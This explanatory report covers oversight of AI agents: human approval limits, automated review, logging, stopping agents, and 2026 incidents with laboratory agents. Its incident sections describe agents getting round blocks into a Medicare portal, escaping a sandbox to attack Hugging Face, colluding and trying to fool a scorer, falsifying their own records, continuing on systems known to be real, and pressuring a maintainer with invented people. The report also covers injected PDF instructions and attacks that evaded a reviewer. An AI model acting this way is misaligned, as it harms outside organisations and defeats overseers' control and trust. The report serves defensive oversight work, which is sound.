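| Yan | 113 people supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond their request | People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of the 7 |
| Wu and colleagues | Survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026 | 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review |

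Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the 97% is not an error rate. Anthropic's experiment is more informative because every tester saw a command that deserved a refusal. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of these commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%. Fewer prompts would therefore help, but even early in a session testers approved about five out of six of these commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, and nothing they approved could do damage, so an employee with a live system to protect might take more care. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative that did better in the experiment.

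The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work. Some of these rejections must come from a preference for another approach rather than a concern about safety. Still, they suggest that people engage more with one meaningful decision than with dozens of small ones.

In Yan's simulation, another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group let through 148 of 245 excessive actions (about 60%), 20.1 percentage points more than the group that approved each action separately. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 themselves. Letting staff write their own rules is therefore not enough to prevent excessive actions if they set most of the rules to "ask".

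Some of Yan's participants may have welcomed the extra actions. But in a company, an employee's approval doesn't authorise a commitment she has no power to make.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not much more careful when approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. The most common type was access to the internet, outside services and connected tools, at 36%. This overlaps with the outbound network traffic that the agencies want people to approve. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The survey relied on self-reports from a sample that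 was not meant to be representative, but it still gives companies a reason to doubt that warning staff about the risks will make them approve actions more carefully.

Many prompts also never appear. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

### How many requests can a person check?

Reviewers have time to approve only a limited number of actions. If a supervisor needs three minutes to check a payment and has two hours a day for the task, she can check 40. An agent that pays 200 invoices a day would need ten hours of her time. If the company sends her only new suppliers, changed bank details and new commitments, and these make up 15% of the total, she receives 30 requests a day and needs 90 minutes.

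On a month-end day with 600 invoices, the supervisor would receive 90 approval requests and need four and a half hours to review them. Any requests she can't get to that day should wait until the next day or go to a second approver. If the system released payments when nobody responded in time, payments would go out without approval when she is busiest.

The agencies' advice on network egress also needs interpretation. An agent may open hundreds of connections in a single task, too many for a person to review individually. A person can instead approve each new destination once, and the network list then allows repeat connections to it. The approver must consider what the agent could upload there as well as what it needs to download.

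At the October conference that MeriTalk reported on, US officials disagreed about how much human involvement is realistic. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies can keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let the tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human "has always to be in the loop".

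Rojas's doubt is persuasive against requiring approval for every step, but less so against the agencies' guide, which concentrates approval on costly and irreversible actions. His alternative also suits some tasks better than others. An employee can correct a badly sorted document after the agent reports back, but by then a payment may be impossible to recover, and a disclosure cannot be undone.

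A company can test its own approvers using the method of Anthropic's experiment, by occasionally inserting test requests with the wrong bank account and counting how many the approvers refuse. If the approvers miss most of them, sending more requests for approval would give little protection.

### Automated review

Another way to reduce the load is to have a second model review the agent's actions. Anthropic calls its version auto mode and made it the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Simple rules first let through actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file. The second model reviews the rest, using the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might sway the review, and the content the agent has read, which might contain injected instructions. A quick check leans towards blocking, and a slower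 check then re-examines any flagged actions. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person decides.

This removes most interruptions. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of those it missed, so 110 would have got past both. Routine human approval therefore added almost nothing to the automated check for plainly dangerous commands.

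The reviewer does worse when the danger depends on what the user wanted. Anthropic tested it on a small sample of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. Asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

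Two other results favor automated review, but less strongly than they appear to. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. However, people may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would widen the gap. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models with automated review. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the models resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own.

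Attackers can also design actions to get past the reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that these are not the miss rates for ordinary work, and it still advises human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

OpenAI is stricter and treats a reviewing model as an advisory check, which should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. The agencies also recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy, but they keep human approval for high-impact actions. For the invoice agent, a reviewing model could pass ordinary invoices without human review, while the payment system enforces the 24-hour limit. A changed bank account would always go to the supervisor,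 even if the reviewing model found nothing wrong.

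## How would a security team notice an unsafe agent and stop it?

In the earlier payment example, a 24-hour limit caps the invoice agent's losses at $4,500 a day, but an unnoticed fraud can go on for weeks. To end it, the security team needs records that reveal the bad payments. It also needs a way to stop the agent and any work the agent has handed to other systems.

### What each record should contain

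Telemetry is the set of records that systems produce about what an agent attempted, what the controls allowed and what resulted. Suppose hidden text in a PDF leads the invoice agent to try two things one morning. It tries to pay an invoice into a new bank account, which the payment system refuses. Then it emails a list of suppliers to an outside address, which the mail server accepts. With the minimum fields that OpenAI recommends, the two records might look like this:

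| Field | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9:58 | 10:02 |
| Who started the task | Maya | Maya |
| Agent and task | Invoice agent, task 881 | Invoice agent, task 881 |
| Context, by reference | Invoice 4471 | Invoice 4471 |
| Policy in force | Pay only accounts in the supplier records | No limit on email recipients |
| Tool and destination | Payment system, unknown account | Mail server, outside address |
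| Approval or refusal | Refused | Allowed without approval |
| Effect | None | One email sent, with 300 suppliers' bank details |

OpenAI wants responders to be able to tell a blocked attempt from an unauthorised action that succeeded. Here, the payment was refused and cost the company nothing, but the email went through and disclosed 300 suppliers' details. If the company logged only completed actions, it would have no record of the refusal, which came four minutes before the disclosure and was the best warning available.

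OpenAI also asks companies to connect these records with their existing security telemetry. An analyst looking at the refused payment may want to know whether the same machine downloaded an unfamiliar program a minute earlier. This requires both systems to record a common identifier, such as the machine's name, and to keep their clocks synchronized.

### Three logs of the same action

The harness, the gateway and the receiving system can each keep a log of the same tool call, and each log has different gaps.

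| Log | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own log, which the harness writes | The instructions, the model's stated reasons, the steps it proposed and the credentials it used | Anything the harness did not record or a hijacked process altered |
| The gateway's log | The requested action, the authority behind it, and whether the gateway allowed it | Calls that took another route, and what happened after a call went through |
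| The receiving system's log | What the system accepted and what changed | The agent's reasons, and its actions elsewhere |

In the supplier example, the agent's own log might contain the line "sent payment query to supplier", because the model wrote that description after reading the attacker's text. The gateway's log would show a call to the email tool. The mail server's log would show the recipient's address and the attachment's size, which would reveal the theft.

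The receiving system's log is the most independent of the three because neither the model nor the harness writes it. It also covers calls that never passed through the gateway, including those made from another machine with a stolen token. However, an agent with administrative rights over the receiving system, such as the mail server, might be able to delete entries there too.

The logs kept by the systems an agent connects to also have gaps. Some systems record changes but not reads, so their logs would not show the theft of a customer list. Others record only the name of a shared service account, which doesn't identify the agent. When an outside company runs the service, the customer may see only the part of the log that its subscription includes. A security team should check for these gaps before it connects the agent.

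Records from the machine itself, called endpoint telemetry, can fill some of the gaps. For example, if the agent runs a script that copies files to a USB drive, neither the gateway nor any receiving system would have a record of it. OpenAI notes that endpoint telemetry helps establish the state of the agent and its workload at the time of an action.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. They warn that tools may operate outside the boundary that the company monitors. Comparing call totals is an easy first step. If the gateway recorded 400 calls to the customer database on Tuesday and the database recorded 520 under the agent's identity, 120 calls bypassed the gateway, and somebody should find out how.

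### From records to alerts

Logs help after an incident, but to notice one in progress, the company has to decide which entries should trigger an alert. The Directorate and its partners suggest using fixed rules, baselines of normal behaviour, and checks for differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. They also tell companies to prioritise cases where a guardrail was triggered or a human reviewer refused an action.

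An agent that makes 20 calls a minute makes 9,600 in an eight-hour day. If a baseline wrongly flags 0.5% of them, analysts receive 48 false alerts a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes four hours. A company with ten such agents would need five full-time analysts just to review false alerts, and the analysts would probably start dismissing alerts unread, as employees do with permission prompts.

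Rules for events that should almost never happen produce far fewer false alarms than baselines do. For example, a rule can flag a call that the invoice agent makes when it has no open task, or any use of its token from an unfamiliar machine. Repeated refusals followed by a success also deserve attention because they can mean the agent has found a way around a control. Baselines are better for slower changes, such as an agent reading slightly more customer records each week, and an analyst can review those once a day.

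### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach tested detection at both OpenAI and the organisation whose system the agent entered. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

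| Australian date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists | 88 |

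OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare portal. According to OpenAI's email, it found that the server would run commands submitted through the site's public reporting page without a login. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file.

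OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted anything or kept a way back in. It told Information Age that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

The harm was small, but detection was poor on both sides. Services Australia did not find the intrusion on its own. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without his company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent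 hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

There may have been warning signs. Albanese said that blocks had been telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. A monitoring rule can flag a series of refusals followed by unusual server activity, provided the server records them. But refused requests from automated programs are routine on a public website, so the pattern would have been harder to spot there than if a registered agent had behaved the same way inside a company.

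OpenAI was in a better position to notice because it ran the agent and had records of what the agent did, but up to 54 days passed before its security team documented the breach. The team found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, a review OpenAI began after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. The records were good enough to reconstruct the event, but no alert had prompted anyone to check them in June.

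OpenAI took at least another 29 days to tell the victim. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned to inform people even with partial information. OpenAI sent its warning to an email address meant for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m., and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia saw it. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email. Companies can cheaply avoid delays in reading such warnings by monitoring their security addresses at weekends and by telephoning when they have to warn someone else.

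OpenAI documented the breach in August, too late for an emergency stop to prevent it. Revoking credentials would not have helped in June either, because the agent had used none to get into the portal. OpenAI could have stopped the access only with a control that acted during the run, such as a tighter limit on the destinations the agent could reach or an alert that paused it. Services Australia's remedy was to repair the portal. Information Age reported that the minister responsible wanted the portal's data moved to the government's newer, better-protected site.

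In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately, to monitor more closely while it trains new models, and to review its agents' tests back to November 2025. More than 100 organisations worldwide have received notices about incidents involving its agents. The case shows that a well-resourced company can hold evidence of a breach for weeks without knowing it, but it is weak evidence about how often an office agent's misconduct goes unnoticed, because it concerns a laboratory's test of an unreleased model.

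### How much to keep, and for how long

OpenAI found the June breach in August only because it still had the records. A company that deleted its agents' logs after 30 days would have had nothing to search. But keeping everything is expensive. Information Age reported that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models help review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated graphics processors.

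An ordinary company has far less data, but much of it is repetitive. At each step, the harness sends the model the task and all the results so far. If it saves this full text every time, the same invoice may appear in the log forty times. Suppose a short record of an action takes 1 kilobyte and the full text behind it takes 200 kilobytes. At 9,600 calls a day, the short records take up less than 10 megabytes a day and the full text about 1.9 gigabytes.

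The Directorate and its partners acknowledge that agents' logs are large, loosely structured and often useless for oversight, and they recommend logging methods that use less storage. One way is to save each document once and refer to it by a fingerprint. The text used in forty steps of one task then takes up little more space than the documents themselves.

Privacy is a harder problem because the guides give differing advice. The Directorate and its partners want companies to monitor user prompts, tool calls, and the agent's memory and internal reasoning. OpenAI recommends that companies keep references and details of decisions, and minimise or redact sensitive content. A full log of the complaints agent's work would hold copies of customers' letters, some with medical or financial details, and many more people might be able to open the log than the customer database. The log could also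 reveal how closely the company watches its staff.

OpenAI's approach is sensible for routine records. But if the company removes the text of the malicious PDF, it may never find out why the agent emailed the supplier list. A reasonable compromise is to keep the short action records for a year or more, and to keep the full text for perhaps 90 days in a separate store that only investigators can open. Ninety days would have covered OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case. Privacy law may require a shorter period for some data.

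Some companies will use another agent to search the logs. OpenAI supports this but warns that the evaluation could leak data. The agent searching the logs will read any text an attacker has put in them, so it also needs protection from prompt injection. It should not be able to send anything outside the company.

### Stopping an agent takes several operations

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single button exists to shut down powerful AI systems, which run across multiple computers. The article is about rogue AI that could threaten humanity, but an office agent's work is also spread across machines. Its harness may run on one server and its model on a provider's server, while jobs wait in a queue on a third.

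OpenAI states that ending a task may not cancel a token already issued to another service, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. A complete response to a hijacked invoice agent could involve six operations:

| Operation | Where it happens | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the process | The harness, or the machine it runs on | The agent continues to choose and take steps |
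| Stop new credentials | The authorisation server | A restarted agent obtains new tokens |
| Revoke existing credentials | The authorisation server and the receiving systems | Tokens already in circulation still work |
| Halt sub-agents and queued work | Other agents, schedulers and job queues | Delegated tasks and scheduled payments still run |
| Disable the connector | The gateway | Other agents can use the same compromised tool |
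| Repair the damage | The receiving systems | False records and wrong payments remain |

Completing every step on the list matters more than the order, but ending the agent's process may not stop it for long. Many companies run their software under a program that restarts anything that crashes. This program may restart the agent seconds later, and the new copy will request new credentials. The responder therefore has to turn off the restart as well, or block the agent's identity at the authorisation server first.

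Sub-agents are easy to miss. The Directorate and its partners warn that agents may create them or pass work along chains that operators can't always see. They want every delegation to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. If each delegated job carries the original task number, a responder can search for task 881 and cancel everything that belongs to it. Without that number, the responder has to work out which jobs in the queue came from the hijacked agent while those jobs keep running.

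Disabling a connector affects every agent that uses it. If the attack came through one supplier's PDF, the email connector is probably sound, and turning it off would also stop the complaints agent. If the attack came through a changed tool, every agent that uses the tool is at risk. OpenAI advises removing the narrowest risky capability. But in the first few minutes, a team often can't tell which capability that is, so it may reasonably block more than necessary and restore the rest once it knows.

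Whether the damage can be repaired depends on what the agent did. A database administrator can restore deleted records from a backup, and a bank may be able to recall a payment if the company calls quickly. Nobody can recall the supplier list, but the company can warn the 300 suppliers that someone may impersonate them, and can verify any change of bank details by telephone.

The Directorate and its partners also recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent, so that operators can return to one that behaved well. Going back to an earlier version prevents a faulty update from causing more harm, but the team needs a separate backup of the business data to undo the harm already done.

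### The calls that continue after a halt

If a security team halts an agent without revoking its tokens, other services may be able to keep using them to read a large amount of data. Suppose the complaints agent has asked a reporting service to compile customer records and has given it a token for the customer database. The security team halts the agent at 10:15, but the token is valid until 11:00 and the service continues at the agent's usual rate of 20 calls a minute. In those 45 minutes, the service can make 45 × 20 = 900 calls. If each call returns one customer's record, it can read 900 more customers' records after the team has halted the agent.

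| What happens to the token at 10:15 | Last possible call | Calls after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it is valid until 11:00 | 11:00 | Up to 900 |
| Nothing; it lasts five minutes and the service can't renew it | 10:20 | At most 100 |
| Nothing; it lasts five minutes and the service can renew it | When someone blocks renewal | No fixed limit |
| The team revokes it, and the database checks every call with the authorisation server | 10:15 | Almost none |

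The figure of 100 assumes the worst case, in which the agent obtained the five-minute token just before the halt. Short lifetimes help much less if the service can renew the token, as happened with refresh tokens in the thefts through Drift. Revocation takes effect immediately only where the database checks each call centrally, as in the last row.

These totals depend on how fast the service makes calls. A service that makes 200 calls a minute could read 9,000 records before 11:00. A cap in the database itself, such as 50 records an hour for this task, would apply no matter what the service did or how long the token lasted.

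The delay before the halt matters just as much. If the agent went wrong at 9:30, it had made 900 calls by 10:15, so finding it 20 minutes earlier would have prevented 400. If a company takes most of an hour to notice a problem, buying a faster stop shortens only the smaller of the two delays.

### Automatic and human triggers

Some damage happens too fast for a person to prevent. *Your company’s AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a real company where an agent gained elevated permissions and carried out a deletion in that time. At 20 calls a minute, an agent can make three calls in nine seconds, while an employee is still opening the alert.

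An automatic trigger can act within a second, but it also acts on false alarms. If it halts the invoice agent by mistake twice a month and each halt takes half an hour to clear, the company loses a tolerable hour of work a month. With forty false halts a month, it would lose 20 hours, and somebody would probably switch the trigger off. Attackers can also exploit the trigger. For example, a competitor who learned that suspicious attachments stop the invoice agent could send one every morning.

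OpenAI would limit automated responses to clearly bounded containment steps that the company has approved in advance, and would leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people. The Directorate and its partners recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and triggering alerts or pauses when monitoring finds unusual patterns. The two positions are compatible. For example, if the invoice agent emails a large attachment to a new address, the system could immediately remove its permission to send email and make payments but still let it read invoices. A person would then decide whether to halt the agent.

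At the October conference, Fortinet's Felipe Fernandez said that the employees responsible for an agent "need to have a kill switch", MeriTalk reported. This makes sense because Maya will recognise a strange payment sooner than an analyst who has never processed an invoice. She may be able to halt the agent but not revoke its tokens, so her switch should also alert the security team. If the agent works at night, the company needs either someone on duty with authority to stop it or automatic limits. Running the agent only during office hours is a cheap alternative for work that isn't urgent.

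Suppliers advertise that they can stop agents very quickly. *The Agentic Kill Switch* (Shah, 2026) says the security company Straiker's product lets people take agents offline "in seconds", but this is a seller's claim about its own product. Buyers should ask whether the time is counted from when the agent misbehaves or from when a person presses the button, and whether "offline" includes tokens that other services hold.

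### The cost of stopping halfway

An abrupt halt can cause errors. Suppose the team halts the invoice agent after it has sent a $3,200 payment but before it has marked the invoice as paid. When the team clears the alarm and restarts the agent, it finds the invoice still marked as unpaid and pays it again.

An established way to prevent duplicate payments is to give each payment a unique reference, such as the invoice number, and have the payment system refuse a second request with the same reference. Another is to let the agent finish its current step before stopping it. This suits an agent that has made a mistake, but it is a bad idea for a hijacked agent, because the current step may be a theft.

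Check Point, a security company, argued in November 2026 that stopping an agent should be a last resort. According to the Finnish technology outlet ETN, the company says a system should immediately and automatically stop an agent that an attacker has hijacked, because people can't react as fast as software. Far more often, in its view, an agent goes too far in pursuing its task, for example by using a tool it shouldn't or deleting files that are in its way. Stopping it then also stops useful work, such as a software migration or a customer's request. If security tools interrupt work too readily, users start to look for ways around them.

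Check Point proposes "agentic steering" for these cases. Software compares each planned action with the original task, allows safe actions, and blocks dangerous ones while offering the agent a safe alternative. In the company's own experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents completed their tasks almost as often as they did without protection. These were research tests, not tests of a commercial product. Check Point also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells runtime control for agents, according to Help Net Security's *Check Point unveils AI Defense Plane*.

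The argument about cost is sound, and steering the agent seems better than halting it for the subscription renewal. The system could refuse the payment and have the agent send Maya a note about the lapsing contract. The other invoices would still go out on time.

Overeager and hijacked agents are hard to tell apart while the problem is happening. An unexpected payment, for example, looks the same in the payment system in either case. Steering also needs software that can judge whether an action belongs to the task, and Anthropic's automated reviewer was worse at that than at spotting plainly dangerous commands.

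In the Medicare case, the agent met refusals and found a way around them. It already had access to public data and still went further, so offering a safe alternative, such as the published statistics, might not have satisfied it, although Check Point could argue that a bare refusal invites workarounds. A company that adopts steering should therefore set a limit on it. For example, the system could pause the agent and call a person after a third blocked attempt at the same goal, much as Anthropic's automated review does after three blocks in a row.

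### Drills

OpenAI asks companies to document, for each agent in production, who responds to an incident, how to stop unsafe work and what must happen before the agent resumes. It also asks them to rehearse their response to at least a compromised capability and an attempted transfer of sensitive data before giving an agent broad autonomy. The Directorate and its partners want companies to test their response plans and teams regularly. Neither guide reports the results of a drill or says how quickly a company should be able to stop an agent.

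A company can measure how long its own team takes to notice and stop an unsafe agent. In a test environment with invented customer records, its complaints agent could receive a message with a harmless hidden instruction to export data. One team member would know about the drill, and the others would respond as they normally do. The team would record when the instruction took effect, when the first alert appeared, when someone decided to act and when the process halted. It would then check the database's own log for the time of the last call the database accepted.

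Suppose those times are 10:00, 10:04, 10:12, 10:15 and 10:52. The harness would show that the agent stopped after 15 minutes, but the database would have accepted its token for 52 minutes. The longest delay, 37 minutes, came after the halt, so the team should fix revocation before speeding up its alerts. It could then repeat the drill on a Saturday night, when fewer people are on duty.

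## What did the 2026 incidents with AI laboratories' agents show about these controls?

In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and at the UK's AI Security Institute attacked real organisations. Anthropic found in the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. Few office agents resemble these agents, which were all taking hacking tests. But their operators relied on several controls from the checklists, including network limits, monitoring and the ability to stop a run, and published enough dates and numbers to trace where those controls failed.

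### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents attacked it while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a given weakness. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but it could reach an internal service that supplied approved software packages. Many agents used the same credential for that service.

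OpenAI published a technical report in August with this sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs use the package service to leave one another notes and, by 26 May, to reach the internet; an internal team notices some of this |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to the test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
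| 5 July | After the service breaks down, responders discover the takeover, take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the connection, and it stops the test |

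The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, obtained credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

The network boundary failed. It blocked direct connections to the internet, but the package service was allowed to fetch software from outside, and flaws in that service let the agents reach the internet. OpenAI had provided the service as a safer substitute for internet access. OpenAI repaired the flaw it knew about and removed the shared credential from new tests, but less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents had internet access through a different flaw.

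The monitoring worked better than the response to its alerts. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and responders correctly traced it to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response, and that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know in early July how much the agents were communicating.

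OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary. An ordinary company can adopt the new rule without buying anything, but some of the pauses will be unnecessary.

The alert that finally ended the test was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect its test with the intrusion, though Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

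Stopping the agents took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of experimental models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July they found another version still running. A company needs an up-to-date inventory of its running agents to avoid the same problem. Earlier agents had also left key material in the package service. On 19 July, agents running a different model found it and used it to regain administrator access.

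### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Tens of thousands of agents ran in the tests, so the attackers were at most a few percent of the total.

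Impossible tasks seem to have pushed agents towards the attack. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. An office agent can also get stuck, for example on an invoice that matches no purchase order. Giving it an accepted way to report failure would probably make it less likely to look for a workaround.

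OpenAI and the investigators explain the attack differently. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to find the solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer and went to great lengths to defeat that check, but the investigators understand that OpenAI had not built it.

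Some agents also tampered with their own records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had in places made it look as if it had run a different command. All the cases they saw were small in scale. OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read, so the two accounts may cover different attempts or different logs. Either way, the finding supports the agencies' advice to keep logs where agents can't alter them and to compare an agent's own log with the receiving system's.

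OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the attack, its production harness and instructions reduced the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during the test more than 100-fold. Its automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. OpenAI also believes its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

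These results matter to customers because they use the products with the safeguards on. But OpenAI ran the experiments itself, already knowing about the attack, and did not report how many false alarms the same monitoring would raise in ordinary work. An alert a day in advance would also have given less warning than the one on 27 June, which did not lead anyone to stop the test.

### Anthropic's three incidents

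OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Six of those runs had led to break-ins at three organisations.

The tests asked Claude to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's systems. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

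| Model | Runs | What it did | What it did when signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials it had taken from a security company | Considered the possibility, then decided it was still in a simulation |
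| Internal test model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic and Irregular both thought a network limit was in place, but it was missing, so the models did not have to escape from anything. Either company could have discovered this by trying to open an outside web page from a test machine. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every path to the internet beforehand would have helped.

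The models were falsely told in their prompt that they had no internet access. This may have made matters worse, because it led them to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks they might have behaved differently if they had been told they were online. A company should therefore check any statement in an agent's instructions about what the agent can reach, and update it when the network changes.

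The earliest incidents went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, from April until Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic had the transcripts but did not watch the runs as they happened. On the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, it stopped all its cyber tests, and it notified the affected organisations four days later. It had reached two of the three by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

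Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. Anthropic sells the models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but it fits the missing network limit. It fits the four runs of Opus 4.7 less well, because the model recognised each time that it had reached a real system and carried on. Only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three incidents that were not part of a controlled comparison, so a company should not rely on a newer model to stop itself.

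### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. In late July it ran a hacking challenge for agents 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
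|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the volunteer who approves changes, but the volunteer spotted the code and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

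The agents did not break out of their sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed.

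AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. At OpenAI, 23 days passed between the alert on 27 June and the end of the test. Both organisations had monitoring that raised an alert and a way to stop their agents. The main difference was what staff decided to do.

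About 8% of AISI's runs included an unsanctioned action, and one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in. These rates aren't comparable, because AISI counted any significant action outside the test's scope, whether or not it succeeded, and all its agents had internet access and a difficult task. The gap between the rates is a good reason not to apply either one to an office agent.

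Google and Meta have made disclosures too, which TechRadar mentions in its article on NIST's guidance.

### Broken isolation and access that was too wide

In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (2026), Badal Bhushan, who designs identity and permission systems for companies' agents, separates two kinds of failure. In a containment failure, an agent defeats a control to gain access, as at OpenAI. In an authority failure, the agent uses access it already has for something outside its task, as at AISI.

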